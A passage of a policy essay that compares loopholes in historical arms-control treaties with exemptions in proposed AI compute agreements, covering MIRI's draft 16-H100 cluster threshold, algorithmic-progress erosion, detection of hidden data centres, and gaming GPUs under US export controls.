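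All 21 other signatories rejected the Soviet claim, and the United States held back ratification. In May 1991 President Mikhail Gorbachev sent the chief of the general staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, to Washington with orders "not to come home without this problem being resolved", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*.

They settled the dispute the next month, when Moscow agreed in the *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) to reduce its other forces by as much equipment as the navy held, so that the total would stay within the treaty's limits. From then on, land-based equipment would count "irrespective of assignment" unless a written rule exempted it. The rocket forces' armoured personnel carriers stayed exempt as internal security vehicles, but under a cap and with no tanks or artillery alongside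 them. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements* explains that neither side had to give up its reading of Article III.

The settlement was less strict than its totals. The Soviet Union had to eliminate only half of the 933 tanks inside the treaty's area. It could move the other half out if it destroyed or converted as many tanks beyond the Urals. Under another exemption, it could meet 753 of the 1,725 armoured-vehicle reductions (44 per cent) by modifying a carrier called the MT-LB. Workers removed the seats along one side and welded in ammunition racks, and the vehicle became an exempt "look-alike" because it could no longer carry a full infantry squad.

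The largest Soviet move was lawful. Soviet diplomats said the army had sent about 8,000 tanks to Asia or to depots beyond the Urals before the signing, more than eight times the number in the naval dispute. In March 1991 a British minister told Parliament that the stockpile there was a cause for concern "while not illegal under the treaty" (Hansard, 1991). The Soviet Union later made a political pledge to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks east of the Urals, but the treaty did not require it to.

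### Four kinds of failure

These cases failed in different ways, and a rule that prevents one kind of failure may do nothing about another.

| Kind of failure | What the owner does | Main example | What outsiders could see | Did it break the treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False purpose | Claims an exempt use for an item built for a limited one | Krasnoyarsk radar | Inland site, inward direction, same design as warning radars | Yes |
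| Reversible conversion | Disarms an item, then restores it | Hiei | Intact hull, modernised sister ships, notice of withdrawal | Mostly no, because the limit had expired |
| Design to the threshold | Builds just inside the line | Treaty cruisers, small carriers | Figures bunched below the limit | No, if the declared figures were true |
| Relabelling | Moves an item to a category that it says does not count | CFE naval units | Sudden transfers and changes in declared data | Yes, according to the other 21 signatories |

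If American intelligence was right about the 9M729 missile, Russia's tests belong in the first row.

Defining an exemption by a measurable property protects well against false claims about purpose, but it encourages states to design weapons that fall just under the threshold. A state can build a 9,750-ton cruiser, for example, without making any false declaration. Drafters can reduce this problem by also capping the number of items below the threshold, as the London treaty did with cruisers. To prevent relabelling, a treaty needs to count everything of a given type, whoever holds it, unless the text expressly exempts it. The CFE signatories agreed to this rule only after the dispute.

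Violations and lawful evasions also need different remedies. The United States could object to the Krasnoyarsk radar under the ABM Treaty as written, but other navies had no grounds to object to small carriers until they changed the rule, which took eight years.

### Do exemptions usually fail?

The famous cases make exemptions look worse than they are. Of the three battleships kept for training under the London treaty, only Japan's Hiei went back to the fleet, while the American Wyoming and the British Iron Duke stayed out of it even during the Second World War. START I's exemptions for space launches, tests and training led to arguments about boundaries and paperwork, but no country is known to have used them to hide a force.

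Even the treaties with the worst disputes had exemptions that worked. The United States built a large phased-array radar on Shemya Island in Alaska, partly to watch Soviet missile tests. The Soviet Union asked about it in 1975 and then dropped the matter. In the CFE dispute, most of the uncounted equipment fell under none of the seven written exceptions, and the Soviet Union had tried to add an eighth.

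Failed exemptions are better remembered than successful ones. According to Reagan's *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives* (1987), the Krasnoyarsk radar prompted a 416–0 vote in the House, whereas nobody votes on a training ship that is used only for training. But secrecy can also hide failures. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 allows countries to keep germs and toxins for protective or peaceful purposes, with no fixed limit on the amount and no routine inspections. The Soviet Union used civilian research as cover for a huge weapons programme. In the same letter, Reagan accused it of running such a programme and cited a 1979 anthrax outbreak that Soviet officials had blamed on contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

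The claim that exemptions tend to fail is unproven, because there is no complete list of treaty exemptions from which to calculate a failure rate, and any such list would miss undiscovered cheating. The cases here support a narrower claim, that the worst failures involved exemptions with a stated purpose but no limit on quantity. The ABM Treaty, for example, did not limit the number or location of space-tracking radars. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets each country keep the most dangerous agents for research and protection, but it caps each country's total at one tonne and provides for inspections, and that allowance has caused no comparable scandal.

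A cap also limits the damage when an exemption fails. Hiei added one ship to the nine battleships Japan was allowed, an increase of 11 per cent. The risk is greater when exempt items are numerous and their owners can combine them, as they can with computer chips.

The Soviet Union backed down over both the radar and the naval units because the United States was withholding a treaty that Moscow wanted. Japan had already left the naval treaties when it rebuilt Hiei, and the other powers had no agreement to withhold.

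## What do draft AI agreements leave unmonitored?

No treaty limits AI computing yet, so exemptions for AI hardware exist only in proposals. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a complete draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published in November 2025 and later revised. The United States and China would lead the agreement, each with a veto, and a new technical body would coordinate inspections. The draft limits both training runs and clusters of chips, but exempts the smallest of each.

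### Which training runs are free?

| Training run | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Nothing |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | A report beforehand with all code and data, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the technical body grants a carve-out |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

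Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each fragment of text, and a common rule of thumb is to use 20 fragments per parameter. At those rates, 10²² FLOP is enough to train a model with about 9 billion parameters, and 10²⁴ FLOP is enough for about 90 billion. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft agreement sets its ban below that level because better algorithms could produce an equally capable model with less compute.

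The separate limit of 10²³ FLOP exists because there were already 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download. The draft acknowledges that nobody can stop people from running those models, so it restricts only large changes to them.

### What is a covered chip cluster?

The draft requires countries to declare every "covered chip cluster" and open it to monitoring. This is any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or of memory. Passing either test is enough:

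- **Computing capacity:** more than 15,824 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which is a TPP of 253,184.
- **Memory:** more than 1,280 gigabytes attached to the chips.

Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

- They are in the same place.
- The total bandwidth between separate machines is above 25 gigabits a second.
- Their owner has networked them to run workloads together.

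The bandwidth figure is 25 times the speed of a one-gigabit home line, but well under 1 per cent of the capacity of a single H100's links. It was chosen because internet connections outside data centres are slower. The third condition covers chips that work together over slower lines, but to apply it, an inspector would have to know what the chips are doing.

The memory test matters for newer chips. Nvidia's H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. Nine H200s hold 1,269 gigabytes and stay exempt, but ten fail the memory test. A standard server with eight of Nvidia's later B200 chips fails both tests, with about 18,000 trillion operations a second and 1,440 gigabytes of memory.

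The wording is ambiguous in two places. Two standard eight-chip H100 servers contain exactly 16 chips. The definition doesn't cover a set of that size, but Article V describes exempt sets as having fewer than 16. Read literally, "any set of AI chips" could also include 17 H100s in 17 different countries. Negotiators would have to define a set, because the parties to START I argued over smaller ambiguities than these.

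Owners of exempt chips may not combine or network them into a covered cluster, rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for banned training. A country may not break up a covered cluster to escape the rules. Governments must also make "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales, but they need not register every chip. The draft rejects full registration, partly because few loose H100-class chips are expected to remain once the covered clusters are registered. START I was stricter, since exempt missiles at launch sites still had to be declared.

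### How much could 16 chips do?

The authors assume that the owner uses 8-bit numbers (FP8), on which an H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second, and gets half of that speed in practice:

16 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or two years. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes and adds the proposed timetable for registering clusters.

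| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | When authorities should have registered clusters this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years | Never |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | Day 1 |

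An exempt cluster can pass the reporting threshold in a week. Its owner would be legally required to report the run, but no inspector would be there to notice if the owner didn't. The paper accepts this because the cluster would need two years to reach 10²⁴, which it calls "somewhat impractical".

That argument is weaker for existing models. Someone with 16 undeclared H100s could download one and pass the 10²³ FLOP limit on further training in about ten weeks, which is practical. Halving the exemption to eight chips would only lengthen this to about five months.

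The timetable also has a gap. Article V gives countries 120 days to find and consolidate all covered clusters, but an appendix allows two years for clusters of between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. A hidden cluster of 50 H100-equivalents could complete a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under eight months.

### Why draw the line at 16?

The threshold is 16 H100s partly because that many cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals owned them, and nobody would exceed it by keeping a few old games consoles. The authors also think that anything a person can train on 16 chips in a realistic time is probably low-risk, provided that governments ban research into better training methods.

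They would have preferred a lower threshold if they could have enforced it. They estimate that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect the search to become "quite difficult" below 100. They chose 16 partly because lower limits looked increasingly infeasible, although they say the technical body might have to lower the threshold to eight.

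The number is a compromise between what is dangerous and what governments can find. Satellites could check START I's caps on test launchers, but this limit's authors doubt that anyone can fully enforce it.

### Carve-outs for medicine and self-driving cars

Article IV, paragraph 4, lets the technical body authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. An exception can allow a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for one between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The paragraph does not limit the size or number of these runs.

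The ABM Treaty's exemption for space-tracking radars had the same weakness, but the AI exemption is better protected. A developer would need permission for an exemption, which either the United States or China could veto, and the chips would be in a declared facility with inspectors.

The paragraph has no test for telling a medical model from a general one. A large language model trained to answer doctors' questions may also be good at programming, depending on what else its developer put in the training data. The technical body could test models under Article XIII, but only after the developer had trained them. A cap on each carve-out, such as 10²⁵ FLOP, would limit the damage from a mistaken approval.

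The draft's definition of a covered cluster applies regardless of who owns the chips, so it includes military and intelligence data centres. This avoids the kind of dispute that arose over Soviet tanks assigned to the navy. Inspections of these data centres might be less intrusive, with more automated checks and less physical access for foreigners.

### Where other proposals draw the line

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, and Nate Soares, its president, suggested a limit of eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. If that means H100s, the limit is half the draft's threshold. If it means B200s, which began shipping in late 2024, the limit is about 18 H100-equivalents, slightly above the threshold.

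Other proposals are far more permissive. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects the limits in 2025 plans by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre. The conversions to H100s below assume 16-bit arithmetic at full speed.

| Proposal | Clusters need monitoring or a licence above | Clusters banned above | Training needs monitoring or a licence above | Training banned above |
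|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 8 top GPUs of 2024 | – | – | – |
| MIRI draft | 16 H100s | No limit | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | – | – | – | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10¹⁷ FLOP a second (about 100 H100s) | 10¹⁹ (about 10,000) | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10¹⁸ FLOP a second (about 1,000 H100s) | 10²⁰ (about 100,000) | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |

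The MIRI draft has a much lower chip limit than Miotti's or Aguirre's plan, but it lets an exempt cluster reach its training threshold sooner. At half of peak speed, the largest cluster that Miotti and colleagues leave unlicensed would need more than six years to reach their training threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and Aguirre's would need about eight months. An exempt cluster under the MIRI draft would reach the draft's reporting threshold in a week, because the draft lowers the training limits further than the chip limit.

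Some critics would prefer a cheaper plan or a later pause, but Scher and colleagues argue that the limits should be conservative because nobody can predict at what scale AI becomes dangerous. Other critics think it reckless to leave so many AI chips in existence, even monitored ones, because a country that broke the agreement could start training at once. If governments scrapped the chips and the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. The authors acknowledge this advantage, but they think monitoring can work and want people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

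In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker objects to the whole approach, arguing that the relationship between computing and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. The MIRI authors largely agree. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but no one can reliably predict that before training it.

### Finding the clusters that nobody declares

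Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, asked which part of an agreement would fail first as dangerous training needed fewer chips. They divided enforcement into watching declared chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones, and concluded that finding hidden chips would fail first. Inspectors can watch a known chip or switch it off however low the limit is, and they can track new chips because very few companies make advanced ones.

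A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for a building of its size. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside. In one test of satellite images, a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

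According to the paper, investigators can find most facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them, but they cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000. The estimate of 10,000 rests on a single open-source analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better, but 10,000 is 625 times the MIRI limit.

The MIRI timetable looks more optimistic partly because it relies on domestic police, who can use sales records, compulsory declarations and interviews. Those tools should work against a private company with 100 chips, but they are less useful to a foreign government that suspects the police of helping to hide chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, and guess that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. They studied only specialised AI chips and left consumer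 GPUs to later research.

### How a fixed line erodes

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computing power, so a fixed FLOP limit allows stronger models each year. Scher and colleagues used an earlier estimate that the computing power needed falls threefold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated a fall of about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

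They combined scores from 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, and modelled a model's capability *C* as:

C = k × log(F) + b

*F* is the training computing in FLOP, *k* measures how much extra computing helps, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* at 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama models, and found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The computing needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of:

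e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Improvement across the three generations ranged from none to fiftyfold. The next table shows how threefold and sixfold rates would affect the exemption for 16 chips.

| Years after signing | Time for 16 H100s to match a 10²⁴ run from the year of signing (threefold / sixfold) | Chip limit that would keep the delay at two years (threefold / sixfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years / 2 years | 16 / 16 |
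| 1 | 8 months / 4 months | 5.3 / 2.7 |
| 2 | 81 days / 20 days | 1.8 / 0.4 |
| 3 | 27 days / 3.4 days | 0.6 / 0.07 |

At the sixfold rate, a single H100 would exceed the threshold within two years. Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites an estimate that a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing each year. At that rate, the $500,000 cluster would cost about $230,000 after three years, and more people could afford one.

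Small training runs may benefit less than these rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that many improvements work best at large scale. For runs of about 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of progress might amount to only a twentyfold gain, compared with an earlier general estimate of 22,000-fold. This is only limited reassurance, because the draft exempts runs of up to 10²² FLOP, a million times larger. Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models, which learn partly from a stronger model's output, though the owner of a small cluster would have good reason to use distillation.

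The draft counters erosion mainly by banning research into better training methods. Without the ban, the authors write, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. The ban might slow the trend, but it could not undo methods developers already know, and a breakthrough could come without warning. The authors note that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computing by itself. An agreement that copied the 16-chip exemption but dropped the research ban would probably need a new limit within a year.

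Recent evidence weakens the case for high training compute limits. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. The ban at 10²⁷ FLOP that Miotti and Aguirre propose would not have stopped any of those models. Anthropic had supported 10²⁶ as a starting point for regulation in California, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

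*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring computing, and suggested that unmonitored chips might already be dangerous. A reply pointed out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more. The worry is also premature for exempt clusters, since 16 H100s would need about 200 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. It is more serious for hidden clusters, because a facility with 10,000 H100s, around the smallest size that Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators can usually find, would need less than four months.

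A limit on results would not erode in the same way. Kaplan discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for companies to adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model gains in the later stage, when developers reward it for good answers. Inspectors also can't measure the loss of a model they don't know about, so an agreement would still need a limit on chips.

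The MIRI draft allows that limit to change. The technical body's director-general could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it. The first cut at the sixfold rate, from 16 to 2.7 H100-equivalents, would make every eight-chip H100 server at a university or small company a covered cluster.

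## Could gaming GPUs be exempted?

Almost no gamer would need a special exemption under the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, has less than half the total processing performance (TPP) of an H100, so a person would need 38 to exceed the limit. An exemption for gaming cards would matter mainly to people who own dozens, or to all owners if the limit later fell to the level of a single computer. The draft leaves its technical body to decide which processors count as AI chips, so gaming cards might or might not count.

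The United States has exempted most gaming cards from its export controls on AI chips since 2023, and Chinese companies have bought large numbers of these cards for AI work.

### How close gaming cards come to an H100

The practical case for an exemption is strong. Shops sell tens of millions of gaming cards a year, mostly to private buyers, so inspectors would have to enter homes to check how people use them.

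Large models are also hard to train on gaming cards. Common training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the software stores several working values alongside each parameter. An RTX 5090 can therefore train a model of about 2 billion parameters on its own, and an H100 can train one of about 5 billion. Larger models have to be split among cards, and gaming cards exchange data slowly.

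| | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launched | 2022 | 2025 | 2022 |
| TPP | 5,285 | 6,704 | 15,824 |
| Memory | 24 GB | 32 GB | 80 GB |
| Fastest link to other cards | 64 GB a second | 128 GB a second | 900 GB a second |
| Cards needed to exceed MIRI's computing limit | 48 | 38 | 17 |
| Cards needed to exceed MIRI's memory limit | 54 | 41 | 17 |

The case against an exemption is that the best gaming cards do arithmetic nearly as fast as data-centre chips. Nvidia rates the RTX 4090 at about 330.3 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

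330.3 × 16 ≈ 5,285

That is a third of an H100. For the RTX 5090, Nvidia advertises 3,352 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, a figure that includes the shortcut for skipping zeros. Removing the shortcut halves it:

(3,352 ÷ 2) × 4 = 6,704

TPP somewhat overstates how well gaming cards perform in training. Training software usually adds up its results in 32-bit numbers to avoid rounding errors, and Nvidia's gaming cards run at half speed when doing this. In ordinary training, an RTX 4090 therefore has closer to a sixth of the speed of an H100, and an RTX 5090 closer to a fifth. Even so, 38 RTX 5090s running at half of their peak 8-bit speed could reach the draft's reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week, or two weeks if they added up results in 32-bit numbers, not counting any delay from slow links between the cards.

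They would also be cheaper. At the launch price of $1,999, 38 RTX 5090s would have cost about $76,000, compared with about $500,000 for 16 H100s. Shortages have since raised prices, and the owner would need computers to put the cards in, but many more people could afford this setup than the H100s.

The share of the world's computing capacity in gaming cards is hard to estimate, partly because many old cards are still in use. Most are much slower than the RTX 5090. The mid-priced RTX 5060 has a TPP of about 1,228, or 8 per cent of an H100's, so ten million of them would have the TPP of about 780,000 H100s. That is not far below the million or so AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten guess would remain unaccounted for, though the gaming cards would be scattered among millions of owners.

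### How American export controls drew the line

The first American export controls, in October 2022, covered chips that were fast and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Gaming cards lacked such links, so they were exempt. Nvidia then made versions of its data-centre chips with slower links for China, the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link test, according to a timeline by Burke and Benson of the hardware review site Gamers Nexus. That brought the RTX 4090, a gaming card, under the controls.

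The new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the Commerce Department's export control office, measured chips by TPP and by performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The bureau added density so that buyers could not get around the limit by using a larger number of small data-centre chips.

A chip received easier treatment if it was "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters". For exports to China, the rule worked like this:

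| Chip's performance | Data-centre chip | Gaming or desktop chip |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Licence | Notice to the bureau |
| TPP of 1,600 to 4,800, density of 5.92 or more | Licence | Exempt |
| TPP of 2,400 to 4,800, density of 1.6 to 5.92 | Notice to the bureau | Exempt |
| TPP of 1,600 to 2,400, density of 3.2 to 5.92 | Notice to the bureau | Exempt |
| Anything lower | Exempt | Exempt |

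Whether a card needed a licence depended heavily on how it was marketed, as two Nvidia cards built around the same chip design show. The L4, a small data-centre card, has a TPP of about 1,940 and a density of 6.6, so it needed a licence. The RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card, is about a third faster and has a higher density, but it was exempt.

The bureau wanted to keep the lower thresholds from catching more and more ordinary products as chips improved. But it had introduced the density test because buyers can combine small chips, and the rule did not account for buyers doing the same with small gaming chips.

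A gaming card with a TPP of 4,800 or more could still go to China under a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The seller had to notify the bureau before exporting and wait 25 days while officials reviewed the sale. If they had no objection, the seller didn't need a licence. The exception didn't cover sales for military use.

According to the bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023), the notice had to include a data sheet showing whether the card was marketed for data centres or consumers, and state the quantity, value and expected use. It also had to name a single end user, and no distributor could be a party. The bureau declined to publish a list of eligible chips because its decision also depended on the buyer and the quantity.

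These conditions suited a company ordering workstations but hardly suited gamers, because a gaming card usually passes through a distributor and a shop, and the manufacturer doesn't know who will buy it. The exception meant for consumer cards was therefore hard to use for selling to consumers, which may be why Nvidia made a slower card instead.

### Cards designed to fit the limit

Nvidia launched the slower card, the RTX 4090D, on 28 December 2023. It had 11 per cent less computing power than the RTX 4090 but was only about 5 per cent slower in demanding games, according to figures that Burke and Benson collected. Its TPP was about 4,707, just under the limit of 4,800.

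Nvidia also said that owners could overclock the card, or run it faster than its rated speed. A 2 per cent increase would have taken it past 4,800. But the limit applied to the card as sold, and PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* reported that the card stayed exempt even inside a larger system.

Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, had warned chip makers that month against redesigning chips to fit just under the limit. Nvidia did so again with its next generation:

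| Card | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | What happened in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB a second | Restricted since late 2023 |
| RTX 4090D | 4,707 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB a second | Legal when launched |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB a second | Never officially sold |
| RTX 5090D | 4,750 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB a second | Orders reportedly suspended in 2025 |
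| RTX 5090D V2 | 4,750 | 24 GB | 1,344 GB a second | Banned by Chinese customs in May 2026 |

Nvidia modified the RTX 5090D less thoroughly than the RTX 4090D, which had fewer working cores than the RTX 4090. 3DTested's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance* describes a card almost identical to the RTX 5090, with the same clock speeds but 29 per cent less AI performance. Gamers lost very little, but the safeguard depended on the limiter staying in place, and Nvidia's earlier limiter on cryptocurrency mining had not lasted.

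In April 2025 the United States also began requiring licences for chips with high bandwidth. TechPowerUp, a hardware news site, quoted a report that put the threshold for memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can read its own memory) at 1,400 gigabytes a second. The RTX 5090D exceeded this, and a board maker was reportedly told to suspend orders. Nvidia responded with the RTX 5090D V2, whose bandwidth was 4 per cent below the threshold.

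China's customs authority then banned the V2 card in May 2026 without warning Nvidia, according to Peddie in *Second best not good enough says China*. Trivium China's *Beijing reportedly bans imports of some gaming chips* (2026) dates the ban to 15 May, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was in Beijing with President Trump.

### The rules in late 2026

The rules no longer get steadily stricter as chips get faster. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse to license exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Officials now consider applications for these chips, which include Nvidia's H200, case by case.

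The RTX 5090 is far below both limits, so it appears to qualify too. But an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and sales to China may not exceed half of American sales of the same product. The buyer must also screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. A cloud company could meet these terms much more easily than a shop. The policy covers only exports from the United States, and most gaming cards are assembled in Asia.

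Other rules depend on who the customer is. Chinese-owned companies need licences for controlled chips even when they operate abroad, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule in November 2026 to stop certain "foreign actors" from using advanced computing based on American technology. These rules could make it harder for Chinese companies to rent computing, which would increase demand for exempt cards.

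### Gaming cards in Chinese data centres

Industry insiders estimate that Chinese technology companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs for AI in a single year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* (October 2026). If each card had a TPP just under 4,800, the total would be about 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough for nearly 19,000 clusters of the size MIRI would exempt.

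Some companies have had gaming cards refitted for servers. In 2025 Chinese AI data centres were reselling RTX 4090D cards with 48 GB of memory, twice as much as Nvidia's version, for almost $6,000 each, according to TechRadar's *Data centers in China are dumping rare 48GB Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* gave a top price of $5,500. An ordinary RTX 4090 launched at $1,599, so buyers evidently valued the extra memory.

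Gamers Nexus visited China for *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) and found independent repair shops that modified banned GPUs. Standard RTX 5090s have also reached China, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s “Banned” RTX 5090s Mysteriously Surface in China* says most would probably be used for AI.

There is good evidence that refitting happens, but little evidence of how many cards are refitted. The million purchases include workstation cards and unaltered gaming cards. TweakTown's *NVIDIA reportedly cuts B40 AI GPU production* (2025) relayed an analyst's view that AI inference in China was "largely dependent" on RTX 5090s and older data-centre chips. The site got this view from a post on X, so it is weak evidence for a national estimate.

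The largest orders are for a card that needs no refitting. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 cards at about $11,400 each, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Nvidia designed the card for professional desktop computers. Stan (2026) writes in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that the three companies plan to use it mainly for inference.

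The buyers will not get most of what they ordered. One of Reuters' sources said Nvidia had told partners to expect 5 to 10 per cent of their orders, and another said the company could make at most three million of the cards worldwide in 2027. Buyers may also have inflated their orders because they expected a shortage. Even 5 per cent of three million would be 150,000 cards.

These purchases also support part of the case for exempting gaming cards. Chinese companies had shown little interest in a similar workstation card a year earlier, when they still hoped to buy something better. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that racks of B300s, a banned data-centre chip, were selling for $2.8 million on the black market. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that if gaming cards were a full substitute. The exempt cards are a second choice, but at this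 scale they still provide a great deal of computing power.

### Three ways to write the exemption

An AI agreement could exempt cards by their marketing label, their measured performance, or their memory and links.

| Rule | An RTX 5090 in a home | An RTX 4090D refitted with 48 GB | Does refitting defeat the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt cards marketed for gaming | Exempt | Exempt | Yes |
| Exempt cards with a TPP below 4,800 | Not exempt | Exempt | Yes |
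| Exempt cards with up to 32 GB of memory and no fast links | Exempt | Not exempt | Only if nobody checks the card after sale |

Exempting any chip marketed for gaming would be the easiest rule to apply, but also the easiest to get around. This would be a purpose-based exemption, and the manufacturer would state the purpose while another company decided how to use the card. Nvidia's software licence has barred the use of its gaming cards in data centres since 2017, but Chinese companies have installed them there anyway. A manufacturer could also sell a new AI chip as a gaming product, much as the Soviet Union moved tanks to its navy to try to exempt them from treaty limits.

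A performance limit is harder to dispute, and a laboratory can test it. But it encourages manufacturers to build cards just under it, such as the RTX 4090D and RTX 5090D, which are within 2 per cent of the limit. Navies between the wars similarly built cruisers to just under 10,000 tons. Refitting can also get around the limit, because adding memory lets a card run larger models without changing its TPP.

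Memory size and the speed of the links between cards are closer measures of how useful cards are in groups. But a workshop can add memory after a card leaves the factory. Measuring memory bandwidth, as American officials have done since 2025, would not solve this, because a card's memory can be doubled without changing its bandwidth. Slow links are harder for a buyer to upgrade, but a rule based on links alone would exempt even very fast chips, as the A800 and H800 showed.

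A treaty would be safer if it exempted single cards but counted every card in a cluster, whatever its label. Under MIRI's memory test, 27 RTX 4090Ds refitted with more memory would form a covered cluster, compared with 54 ordinary ones. A data centre with 100,000 gaming cards would have to declare them, but a household with two would not. American export rules lack this safeguard because they apply to gaming chips one at a time.

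Governments would still have to find the clusters. They could ask manufacturers and distributors to report large orders. An order for a million cards would be hard to hide, but governments would be much less likely to notice someone who bought 40 cards from different shops.

This solution works only while the limit is far above one card. If the limit were lowered to match algorithmic progress at the sixfold rate, it would be about 0.44 H100-equivalents after two years. A single RTX 5090 is 0.42 H100-equivalents, so a gamer with two would own a covered chip cluster. The agreement would then need either an explicit exemption for homes or a higher limit.

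## Could university and research clusters be exempted?

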